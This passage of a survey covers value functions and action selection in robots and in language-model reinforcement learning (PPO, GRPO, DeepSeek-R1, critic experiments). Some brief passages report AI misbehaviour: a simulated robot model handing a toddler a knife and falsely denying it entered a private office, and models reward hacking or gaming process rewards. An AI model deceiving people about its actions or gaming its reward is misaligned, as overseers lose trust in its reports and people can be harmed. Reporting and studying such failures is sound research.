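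Kirsh's other objection concerns competing desires. A household robot might rank hunger above thirst and thirst above the look of the food, and attend to thirst once hunger has dropped far enough. This works for a few needs, but someone choosing between a nasty breakfast now and a voucher for a five-course lunch has to consider taste, comfort and diet together, and no short ranking gives the right answer every time. Strict priorities among driving rules have the same weakness.

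Kirsh concludes that a robot with many desires must deliberate. This is a good argument against fixed priorities, but it doesn't show that the robot needs a single number, since it can weigh reasons when deliberating without putting them all on one scale.

Brooks's general reply to such objections, in "Elephants Don't Play Chess", is that nobody dismisses an elephant's intelligence because it can't play chess, and that researchers should be free to start with animal-like skills and extend them. This is a fair defence of the research programme, but it gives little reason to expect that adding layers will produce a robot that can make tea.

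### Priorities against sums in a simulated animal

Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, built a simulated world for testing methods of choosing between actions. It can be used to test how many competing needs a system can handle without a common score. A small animal has to feed, escape predators, avoid other hazards, groom, sleep in its den and reproduce. Tyrrell measured each method by the number of times the animal mates before it dies, averaged over about 1,650 runs.

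Tyrrell left subsumption out of the comparison. In his view it is a way of wiring up a robot and doesn't specify how to combine stimuli or choose between behaviours, so almost any selection method could run on it. His results therefore don't show that subsumption does worse than the methods he tested.

Tyrrell's extension of a robot controller by Rosenblatt and Payton performed best. Every need contributes a numerical preference for or against each action, and the action with the highest combined preference wins. The animal can therefore compromise, for example by fleeing from a predator towards water. Tyrrell added penalties for distant or uncertain rewards, so the animal may choose a little food nearby over a lot of food it remembers poorly. This comes close to choosing by a run-time value estimate, except that a person set the weights.

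Bryson, in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, then put a simpler design called Edmund into the same world. Edmund has a ranked list of priorities, with escaping predators near the top, then mating, and feeding further down. At each moment it follows the highest item whose trigger conditions hold and ignores most of the rest. Some items become inactive for a few steps after acting, so that looking around for predators doesn't crowd out everything else.

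The table gives Bryson's average number of matings per lifetime.

| World | Edmund | Tyrrell's method | Edmund, scarce food | Tyrrell's method, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Altered perception | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Poorer navigation | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Altered movement and energy use | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

Edmund outscored Tyrrell's network in three of the four worlds, and its lead was larger when food was scarce. It was also much simpler, with 26 thresholds against the network's 264 weights. But Bryson had the advantage of a known score to beat. Adjusting six of Edmund's thresholds raised its average by 25%, a gain about twice its lead in the standard world.

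Those six thresholds settle trade-offs that the list of priorities leaves open. An animal that flees at every hint of a predator rarely mates, but it dies young if it ignores predators. Bryson tried random settings in 4,400 runs, retested the best few and kept the settings that produced the most matings. A single number, the count of matings, therefore shaped Edmund much as a training reward would, but Edmund doesn't compute or estimate that number when it acts.

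### Adding a planner on top

Around 1990, at least three groups arrived more or less independently at a robot design with three layers. As Gat describes it, the *controller* runs fast behaviours with little or no memory. The *sequencer* selects which behaviour to run next, using a memory of what has happened so far. The *deliberator* does slow work, such as searching for a route, while the other two keep running.

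Gat's example is Alfred, which competed in a 1993 robot contest. Alfred had to find and deliver a coffeepot. It had a map of the maze it was in, but not its own location. The sequencer made it follow a wall and record each turn. The deliberator compared the turns with the map until only one location fitted, then planned routes to the places where the coffeepot might be. Alfred couldn't detect a coffeepot, so people told it when one was near. A safety routine in the controller stopped the robot if anything came too close, whatever the plan required.

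Alfred was the only robot to complete the task, and one person wrote all its contest-specific code in three days. Purely reactive behaviour isn't enough for the maze, for the reason Kirsh gave, which is that a robot can't see which way to go from where it stands. Alfred overcame this by using memory, a map and a simple search, but it still had no common score for safety, exploration and delivery.

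Robot vacuums brought behaviour-based control into homes. iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, launched the Roomba in 2002. Early models had no map and covered the floor by switching between spiralling, following walls and bouncing off obstacles. Later models used maps and planned their routes.

Many engineers now organize such switching with a *behaviour tree*, a method that spread from video games to robotics. The program runs through the tree many times a second, and each branch returns success, failure or "still running" to the branch above. A *sequence* node runs its branches in order and stops if one fails. A *fallback* node tries its branches in order until one succeeds or is still running. A vacuum robot's tree might begin with a fallback node whose branches are "if the battery is low, return to the dock" and "clean the next strip", in that order. Because the docking branch comes first,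 the robot docks when its battery is low, without comparing the value of charging with the value of cleaning.

Every branch of a behaviour tree reports in the same way, so engineers can often replace one without rewiring the others. This eases the problem that Hartley and Pipitone found with subsumption. Nav2, a widely used robot navigation package, uses behaviour trees to coordinate route planning, driving and recovery from getting stuck. A branch can contain any program, including a planner that scores trajectories, so a robot with no overall value estimate may still maximize a number inside one of its behaviours.

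## Robot policies trained by imitation, and the value functions added to them

Engineers write the branches of a behaviour tree by hand, which is very hard for a job like folding a shirt. It is easier to show the robot how. A person repeatedly steers the robot's arms through the job by remote control while a computer records the camera images and movements. Engineers then train a network to produce the same movements. If the network takes camera images and a written instruction as input, roboticists call it a *vision-language-action model*.

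### How a robot learns by copying

The company Physical Intelligence built one such model, $\pi_{0.6}$, from a model that could already interpret text and images, and added a smaller network that produces movements. Its input is an instruction such as "make me an espresso", the camera images and the positions of the arms. The model first generates the next subtask as text, for example "pick up the coffee cup". It then outputs a short sequence of joint angles and gripper commands, at 50 per second (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$).

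The company trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. For the movements, training minimizes

$$L = \lVert (\omega - a) - f(\eta a + (1-\eta)\,\omega)\rVert^2$$

where $a$ is the movement that the person made, $\omega$ is random noise and $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1. The network $f$ receives a mixture of the two and has to predict the difference between them. When the robot runs, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time until a clean movement remains. Different noise can lead to different movements, which is useful because people do the same job in several ways. The average of reaching left and reaching right around a bottle would knock it over.

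This loss doesn't depend on the outcome. The correct answer is whatever the person did, so training needs no reward or value estimate. The trained robot doesn't compare possible movements by a score either.

### Where copying falls short

Imitating demonstrations usually gets a robot to succeed about half of the time, according to Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), but rarely makes it reliable. If a job takes 50 movements and each independently goes well 99% of the time, the robot will finish without a mistake about 60% of the time. But in practice, a gripper that lands slightly off target puts the robot in a situation that the demonstrations don't cover, where its next mistake is more likely and often bigger. The driving planners that learned from human drivers drifted off the road for the same reason.

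Copying also limits how good the robot can get. If people work slowly by remote control, the robot learns to work slowly.

Practice could help with both problems, but a robot that copied its own attempts would also learn its mistakes. An operator can take over when something goes wrong and show the robot how to recover. These corrections fix large errors but do little for subtler qualities such as speed, and the interruption disturbs the job. The robot needs some other signal to tell good movements from bad ones.

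### Practising with a value function

Physical Intelligence's answer, published in November 2025, was to add a value function. The new model, $\pi^*_{0.6}$, learns each job by repeating four steps:

1. The robot attempts the job many times. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
2. A separate network learns from all the attempts to predict how much time is left until success.
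3. A program uses these predictions to calculate the advantage of each recorded action.
4. The policy trains on all the actions, good and bad, with a marker that tells it which are which.

The reward is the same for every job:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a successful attempt}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failed attempt}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

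With no discounting, a situation certain to lead to success has a value of minus the number of steps left. The constant $C_{\text{fail}}$ is large, so a real chance of failure lowers the value sharply. The value network divides possible returns into 201 bins, predicts a probability for each bin, and averages the returns weighted by those probabilities. It is trained directly on the outcomes of recorded attempts. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated estimators exist, but found this one simple and highly reliable.

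The advantage compares two predictions 50 steps apart:

$$A = \sum_{k=0}^{49} r_{t+k} + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$. Suppose the value network predicts 4,000 remaining steps. If it predicts 3,900 after 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 3,900 + 4,000 = 50, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. If the robot instead fumbles and the prediction rises to 4,100, the advantage is −150.

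Physical Intelligence illustrates why this helps with the *portafilter*, the handled basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine. A robot that picks it up at the wrong angle will struggle to insert it into the machine later. A good value function already drops at the grasp, so it identifies the grasp as the mistake.

The marker is a short text in the policy's input that labels the advantage as positive or negative. An action counts as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold, which the team usually set so that about 40% of the robot's own practice qualified. For T-shirts, which the robot already folded reliably but slowly, the team set the threshold so that only about 10% did. Human corrections always count as positive.

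When the robot works, its input always includes the positive label. The value network is a critic, so it is no longer used at this stage. It also has unusually little influence on the policy, because each of its estimates is reduced to one of two labels before it reaches the policy.

Engineers can strengthen the marker's effect at run time. The policy also trains with the marker left out 30% of the time, so it can produce both its usual behaviour and its marked behaviour. The adjusted policy is

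$$\hat\pi(a) \propto \pi(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid \text{good})}{\pi(a)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Suppose the robot normally grips a cup by the handle 20% of the time and by the rim 80% of the time, but actions marked good are split evenly between the two grips. With $\beta$ at 1, the robot uses each grip half of the time. With $\beta$ at 2, it uses the handle 80% of the time. Amin and colleagues kept $\beta$ moderate because high values can produce overly aggressive movements.

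### What practice achieved

Amin and colleagues measured success rates and *throughput*, the number of successful jobs per hour. They compared the final model with the same model before practice, when it had already been trained on demonstrations of the job. Practice more than doubled throughput for espresso and for button-up shirts, the hardest laundry they measured, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on most of the other tasks.

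Practice made the robot faster with T-shirts and shorts. Its success rate was already close to the maximum, but two rounds of practice, with 300 attempts each and no human corrections, raised throughput by 50%. In cardboard box assembly, throughput fell after the first round and reached twice its original level after the second.

The robot also folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours and assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. The paper lists its longest espresso run as 13 hours, but Physical Intelligence's announcement describes it making drinks from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., a span of 18 hours. Showcase runs like these are weaker evidence than the measured success rates.

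Two other training methods did worse on T-shirts and shorts with the same data and value function. *Advantage-weighted regression* copies all the recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a high advantage. It reached a reasonable success rate, but the robot was slow. PPO was stable only with very small updates, and it didn't perform well either. Both methods struggled to improve on the model as it was before practice.

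This comparison shows that the marker is a good way to use a value function, at least for this task. It doesn't show how much the value function contributes, because all three methods use one. Amin and colleagues don't report a version trained only to copy its successful attempts after the same amount of practice. The gains over the starting model therefore combine the effects of the value estimates, new data and, on most tasks, human corrections.

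The same uncertainty affects their most striking result. They laid out a T-shirt in a way that often made the earlier policy fold it incorrectly, and counted an attempt as a success only if the collar ended up centred and facing up. After two rounds of practice, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. In the main text they credit this to reinforcement learning without human corrections, but in the appendix they list 658 correction episodes for this experiment.

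People still label the outcomes, step in to correct mistakes and reset the scene between attempts. The robot explores little and finds new solutions mostly through chance variation in its movements or a person's intervention.

### One value model for many robots

Physical Intelligence adapts its value function to each job with new practice data. Researchers at Alibaba tried to build one that works on jobs and robots it has never encountered. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RynnValue*, trained it on more than 7,000 hours of recordings from real robots, simulated robots and people wearing cameras. For an image taken at time $t_i$ in a job that finishes at time $t_G$, the correct answer is

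$$v_i = \max(0,\; t_G - t_i),$$

the number of seconds left. The timestamps supply this label automatically once the finishing time is known, so nobody has to grade the recordings.

The network could learn to count images instead of using their content, because later images in a recording are always closer to the end. Huang and colleagues therefore shuffled the images and took them at irregular intervals. To test the network, they had it rank attempts by quality and compared its ranking with the correct order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. RynnValue scored 0.704, compared with 0.159 without shuffling and 0.207 with regular intervals. Robometer, the best earlier model, which had learned partly from comparisons between attempts, scored 0.655.

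They then used RynnValue on a real two-armed robot in three ways.

**As a reward.** The robot loses 1 point for each step until it succeeds, and gets a bonus for reducing the predicted time. Leaving out discounting, the bonus is

$$0.1\,(v_t - v_{t+1}).$$

Going from 20 seconds left to 17 earns 0.3 points, and returning to 20 loses the same amount, so the robot can't gain points by going back and forth. The CARLA driver in the earlier example could gain points by standing still.

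Engineers use RynnValue to filter demonstrations. It scores every segment, and they discard the low-scoring ones before training a policy to copy the rest.

**RynnValue can rank movements at run time.** At each decision, a policy trained by imitation proposes four short sequences of movements and predicts what each would look like. RynnValue picks the sequence with the most predicted progress. PDM-Closed chooses among its 15 trajectories in a similar way, but it scores them with a hand-written formula rather than a learned one.

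| Use | Without either model | With Robometer | With RynnValue | Attempts per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, learning from recordings | 22.5% | 63.8% | 82.5% | 80 |
| Reward, learning by practice | 48.8% | 52.5% | 72.5% | 80 |
| Filter for demonstrations | 35.0% | – | 42.5% | 80 |
| Run-time ranking | 67.5% | 72.5% | 80.0% | 40 |

The evidence is strongest for using a value function's predictions in the reward. Plain imitation succeeded in 23.8% of attempts, and reinforcement learning from recordings that rewarded only success did no better. That method also trains a value function, but only from recordings of the job at hand. Adding RynnValue's predictions to the reward raised success to 82.5%. A value function seems to help much more when it draws on experience from many other jobs.

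The average doesn't show how much the filter's effect varied by task. The filter raised success at putting bread in a basket from 30% to 70%, but success at putting a box in a drawer fell from 40% to zero. Huang and colleagues suspect that the filter threw away useful demonstrations because the cameras can't show whether the grip is firm or the box lines up with the drawer.

The ranking result comes from only two tasks. The increase from 67.5% to 80.0% is a difference of 27 versus 32 successes out of 40, which could easily be luck. Ranking also leaves the policy unchanged, so without RynnValue the robot still succeeds about two times in three with its imitation policy.

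Other teams build value functions from video generators because they expect a network trained to predict how scenes change to judge progress better than one trained mostly on still images. *ViVa* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted a video generator to predict the robot's future joint positions together with a value. When Physical Intelligence's method used this value function, a robot's success rate averaged 80% across folding shirts, packing boxes and tidying paper rolls. Having the network also predict future images made its value estimates worse, even though DreamerV3 depends heavily on reconstructing images.

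### Time left is not everything that matters

These value functions estimate how soon a robot will finish its assigned task. The instruction is part of the input, so the same picture of a cluttered table gets one value for "fold the shirt" and another for "clear the table". The values don't help the robot decide which task matters more.

Physical Intelligence's values can't be compared across jobs, because each job has its own scale. A value of −0.5 means half the time of the longest attempt at that job, and that time is different for a shirt and a box. RynnValue predicts seconds for every job, so its values can be compared. But a robot that chose its own jobs by this number would always pick the quickest one, and would rank a job that was already done highest.

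The reward reflects safety and care only through the success label. For espresso, dropping the portafilter or spilling the coffee counts as a failure. Nearly spilling it is penalized only if it takes extra time or makes failure more likely. Every failed attempt also gets the same penalty, so tearing a shirt is penalized no more than folding it badly. nuPlan's driving score has the same flaw because it gives zero to every serious crash.

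Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their targets assume the aim is roughly to finish as fast as possible, and they suggest adding terms for energy, safety and precision. Designers would then have to decide how many seconds a safer movement is worth, which is the same weighting problem as in classical planning.

### Gemini Robotics 2.5

Google DeepMind released its latest vision-language-action model on 10 November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable model of this type. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, and its success rates were 30% to 100% higher than an earlier model's, depending on the type of task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% to 93%, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%.

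DeepMind also tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk containers and sorted them into the order the line needed, succeeding 96% of the time. DeepMind didn't disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long the trial lasted. As 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) explains, one model kept track of the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. This division resembles the one between sequencer and controller in the three-layer robots of the 1990s.

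Gemini Robotics 2.5 shows how far vision-language-action models have come, but none of these figures indicates whether a value function helped to train it, so it isn't evidence for or against adding one.

### Language models at the controls

A general language model can also control a robot by writing code, without first learning to imitate demonstrations of the task. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had several models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model ran in a coding agent's loop, like the Codex loop described at the start. It had five practice attempts at a task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and layouts.

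OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 43. Astra made no mistakes at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk to a destination. But the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none put any laundry into the washing machine.

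As in the Codex loop, no separate value function ranks the possible actions. The lessons from practice were in the models' files, not in a critic. The results are evidence about control at run time, not about how the models became capable.

$\pi^*_{0.6}$ also does laundry well, though folding a shirt on a table and carrying clothes to a machine are different tasks on different robots. It isn't clear which approach is ahead overall. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in an index that combines several robot benchmarks, above every model designed for robots. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports a more mixed result from a simulated contest. Four language models beat the specialized robot policies at following instructions and judging space, but all four lost to one of those policies, Paimon, at jobs such as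 opening doors and pouring.

Language models have at least read about many things that a time-to-completion estimate leaves out, such as privacy and the safety of children, but they don't reliably apply this knowledge when they control a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five Claude models on the same everyday situations in writing and in a robot simulation. In writing, the models almost always behaved well. In the simulation, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The scenarios were designed to provoke failures, so the failure rates don't predict how often household robots would fail. The models often misunderstood their surroundings, but that can't explain every failure. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office when it knew or suspected that it had.

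## How language models are trained with rewards, with and without a value function

Language models start their training without any reward. A network learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) started from a model that had been trained this way on 14.8 trillion tokens. This stage is imitation, much like training a robot on demonstrations, because the correct prediction is whatever came next in the text.

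Developers then usually give the model example answers to copy, a stage called *supervised fine-tuning*. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another network scores them, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. A program can give a maths answer 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 otherwise, and it can run code against tests. For requests such as "write a polite email", developers train a *reward model* on pairs of answers, one better than the other, and it then gives any new answer a single score.

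In language model training, the situation is the text so far, and each new token is an action. The reward usually comes only once, after hundreds or thousands of tokens. PPO and GRPO differ mainly in how they divide credit for that reward among the tokens.

### PPO: a value for every partial answer

According to *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026), PPO's critic is typically a copy of the language model that outputs one number for each partial answer, an estimate of the expected final reward.

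Suppose a model works on an equation in three steps, gets the wrong answer, and receives a reward of 0. The table shows the critic's estimates and two ways to turn them into advantages.

| Step | Value before | Value after | Advantage from the next estimate | Advantage from the final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the equation | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Drops a minus sign | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
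| States the answer | 0.2 | (ends with reward 0) | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Comparing each estimate with the next one identifies the dropped minus sign as the mistake and gives the good first step some credit. These advantages are only as reliable as the critic. Comparing each estimate with the final reward is safer, but it also penalizes the first step for a later mistake.

PPO can mix the two. With no discounting, its advantage is

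$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

where each $\delta$ is the prediction error from one step to the next. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the first column of advantages, and setting it to 1 gives the second. DreamerV3's critic uses the same kind of mixture for its targets.

PPO then adjusts the language model to increase

$$\begin{cases} \hat A_t \times \text{the smaller of } \rho_t \text{ and } 1+\epsilon & \text{if } \hat A_t \text{ is positive}\\ \hat A_t \times \text{the larger of } \rho_t \text{ and } 1-\epsilon & \text{if } \hat A_t \text{ is negative}\end{cases}$$

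averaged over tokens. Here $\rho_t$ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a token has a positive advantage, making it up to 20% more likely raises the score, but going further earns nothing extra. The limit stops a few lucky answers from changing the model too much.

### GRPO: comparing answers to the same question

GRPO has no critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and GRPO compares their rewards:

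$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage. If the right answer contains a false start that the model later corrected, training makes the false start more likely too. GRPO relies on many answers to average out such errors. When all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

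In GRPO, the group's average reward partly replaces the critic. An average of 0.25 is an estimate of how often the model currently gets this question right, which is the value before the first token. GRPO does not estimate the value at any later point.

Removing the critic doesn't remove the single number that drives learning. In both methods, the update pushes each token's probability up or down in proportion to its advantage. PPO can give each token a different advantage, whereas GRPO gives the whole answer one. (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, argue that under idealized assumptions even the critic-free update carries information about value.)

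### DeepSeek-R1 turns away from critics

Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO, starting from the text-prediction model without supervised fine-tuning. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, plus a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. Each update used 512 answers, 16 to each of 32 questions. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps.

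The answers also grew much longer. The model increasingly checked its work, went back and tried other approaches, although the reward depended only on the result and the format. A model can therefore learn to abandon a bad line of reasoning without a value function. The starting model mattered a great deal, since Guo and colleagues found no meaningful improvement on AIME when they trained smaller models of 7 and 16 billion parameters the same way.

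R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the team added supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples before reinforcement learning. They then had the model generate new answers and kept the good ones. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that the resulting training set had about 800,000 examples, including some that don't involve reasoning. The team fine-tuned on these, then ran a second round of reinforcement learning that added reward models for helpfulness and safety. They used those rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

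The paper gives three main reasons for leaving out a critic:

- A critic is usually about as large as the language model, so it takes a lot of memory and computation.
- It is hard to predict the final reward from a partial answer, especially when the model may later revise or contradict what it has written.
- PPO needs more tuning. On a set of maths problems, it did considerably worse than GRPO with $\lambda$ at 0.95, a common default, and came close to GRPO with $\lambda$ at 1.

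The last result is evidence about $\lambda$ more than about critics. The final reward's weight in the first token's advantage is multiplied by $\lambda$ for every token in between. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, that weight after 1,000 tokens is about 5 × 10⁻²³, so the training signal for early tokens comes almost entirely from the critic's estimates. With $\lambda$ at 1, a token's advantage doesn't depend on the critic's estimates for later tokens.

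Useful settings may lie in the narrow gap between these values. Venkatraman and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.99989, which leaves the final reward about 40% of its weight after 8,192 tokens, and their model earned clearly higher rewards than with $\lambda$ at 1. They tested this on only one set of tasks, with two training runs per setting.

### DeepSeek's failed experiments

Guo and colleagues also tried a *process reward model*, which scores whether each reasoning step is correct, whereas a critic predicts how the whole answer will turn out. They had trouble defining a step in general reasoning and deciding whether an intermediate step was right. Labels from other models could be unreliable, and people couldn't label enough steps by hand. The language model also learned to get high scores without reasoning better. Process rewards were good for ranking finished answers, but in large-scale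 training their benefit was small relative to the extra computation.

They also tried tree search, inspired by AlphaGo. The language model divided its answers into parts, and a value model guided a search through possible continuations. They then trained both models on the answers the search found, intending the models to improve each other over repeated rounds.

This ran into two problems. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves, and limiting how far the search could branch sometimes left it stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also relied on a value model at every step, and the team struggled to train one that judged partial answers accurately. The system never achieved the steady improvement that AlphaGo did. Search with a value model trained in advance could still improve answers at run time, which fits the earlier finding that the critic left over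 from PPO training helps when used in a search.

Guo and colleagues caution that their failures don't rule these methods out. Even so, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) report in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that most open-source developers stopped using critics after DeepSeek-R1. GRPO needed less memory and was simpler to program, and developers didn't trust the value estimates.

### Sutskever's argument for value functions

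Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company SSI, argued for value functions in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He pointed out that the usual training method learns nothing from a long attempt until it ends. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Similarly, with a value function, a model that concludes after a thousand steps that an approach is hopeless could learn not to choose it, long before submitting a solution.

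Patel raised DeepSeek's objection that partial answers are too hard to evaluate. Sutskever called this "such lack of faith in deep learning" and said he fully expected developers to use value functions in the future, if they weren't already.

Sutskever also compared value functions to emotions. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. A single case recalled from memory is weak evidence about AI training. The chess argument is stronger, but it depends on the critic being right, and Sutskever offered no experiment.

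He expects value functions to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but thinks developers can get the same results without them, "just more slowly". He thinks a more basic problem is that models generalize much worse than people.

### More than 1,200 training runs

If the benefit is efficiency, it should depend on how much data each update uses. Wei and colleagues at Scale AI tested this in November 2026 with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. They compared PPO's and GRPO's advantage estimates at different batch sizes (the number of attempts per update) and kept the rest of the training objective the same.

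The experiments used three kinds of task. In two simulated control problems, a small network balances a pendulum or makes a two-legged "cheetah" run. In the maths task, a model with 3 billion parameters writes a single answer of up to 4,096 tokens. In the terminal task, a model with 4 billion parameters operates a computer by typing commands, for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens.

Wei and colleagues avoided the problem with a fixed $\lambda$ by using a formula from an earlier method called VAPO:

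$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}$$

where $H$ is the length of the attempt. For long attempts, the final reward then keeps roughly the same minimum weight in the first token's advantage, whatever the length. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 this weight is about 0.00005, so PPO relies heavily on the critic's later estimates. It is 0.14 with $\alpha$ at 0.5, and 0.51 with $\alpha$ at 1.5.

The table gives average test scores in percent.

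| Task | Attempts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Maths | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Maths | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Maths | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

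The critic helped when batches were small, but the benefit disappeared as they grew. In maths with large batches, relying heavily on the critic made results worse. DeepSeek used batches of 512, within the range where the benefit faded in maths, so dropping the critic may have done little harm, although its model was more than a hundred times larger than those in this study.

Wei and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple formula. Each update estimates the best direction in which to change the network. They measure the estimate by its cosine with the true direction, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a useless one:

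$$\text{expected cosine} \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

$B$ is the batch size, $\nu$ is the amount of noise, and $c$ is the cosine that an unlimited batch would reach. A critic can reduce the noise, but its errors can also lower $c$, and extra data cannot correct this.

Suppose a critic gives $c$ = 0.9 and $\nu$ = 300, while GRPO has $c$ = 1 and $\nu$ = 1,000. With 100 attempts per update, the expected cosine is 0.45 with the critic and 0.30 with GRPO. With 10,000 attempts, it is 0.89 with the critic and 0.95 with GRPO. The two are equal at about 2,700 attempts.

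The formula's predictions were accurate in the control problems, where the researchers could measure the true direction closely. They did not run this check on language models.

Longer tasks spread one reward over more actions, which adds noise and should favour using a critic. On the pendulum task, GRPO overtook a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic at 4 attempts per update when each attempt lasted 5 actions, at 256 when it lasted 25, and at 65,536 when it lasted 200. On the longest cheetah task, a version of PPO that relied less on its critic was still ahead of GRPO at the largest batch tested.

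The language model results suggest the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence about length because the maths and terminal tasks differ in much more than length, and each terminal score comes from a single training run.

A critic's benefits also have to justify the computation it requires. On the terminal task, PPO with 128 attempts per update performed about as well as GRPO with 512, and took an estimated 91 hours of GPU time compared with 342 for GRPO. The PPO figure excludes about 50 hours of earlier critic training, which all the terminal PPO runs shared. Even with all 50 hours added to a single run, PPO would still use much less GPU time. But at 2,048 attempts per update, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation.

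### Giving the critic the answer

Venkatraman and colleagues, at the French company Mistral, made partial answers easier to evaluate by giving the critic information that the language model doesn't have. In a Sudoku task, the language model fills in one cell at a time while the critic receives the solved grid. A critic without the solution would nearly have to solve the puzzle to determine whether a half-filled grid can still be completed correctly.

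Showing the critic the solution doesn't leak it into the language model's input, and the critic is used only during training. The extra information also doesn't bias training, as long as it doesn't depend on the token being evaluated. A fixed solution meets this condition, but test results from the same attempt don't.

When no solution is available, the critic can be given the other answers in the group and their rewards. Venkatraman and colleagues tried this on predicting a program's inputs and outputs. An ordinary critic did slightly worse than GRPO, and the critic given the extra information did better than both.

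In each of four experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model earned more reward when trained with the informed critic than with the ordinary critic. The informed critic also beat GRPO in all three experiments that included GRPO. Its gain over the ordinary critic was largest in Sudoku, where the ordinary critic had done worse than GRPO. However, the researchers matched the number of attempts but not the amount of computation, so GRPO used less computation.

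Wei and colleagues gave their critics similar information and found almost no benefit in maths. By the last token, the informed critic accounted for 97% of the variation in rewards and the ordinary one for 53%, but the language models trained with them scored within 0.3 points of each other on average. Near the start of an answer, the two critics predicted rewards about equally well. Sudoku may differ because a solved grid makes every move easy to check, whereas a maths solution reveals little about an answer that has barely begun.

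### Deciding when to trust the critic

A critic is often worst at the start of training, when it has little experience. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, therefore let the training program choose between the critic and the group average, depending on which currently predicts better. They compute the *explained variance*:

$$\text{ev} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G-V)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)}$$

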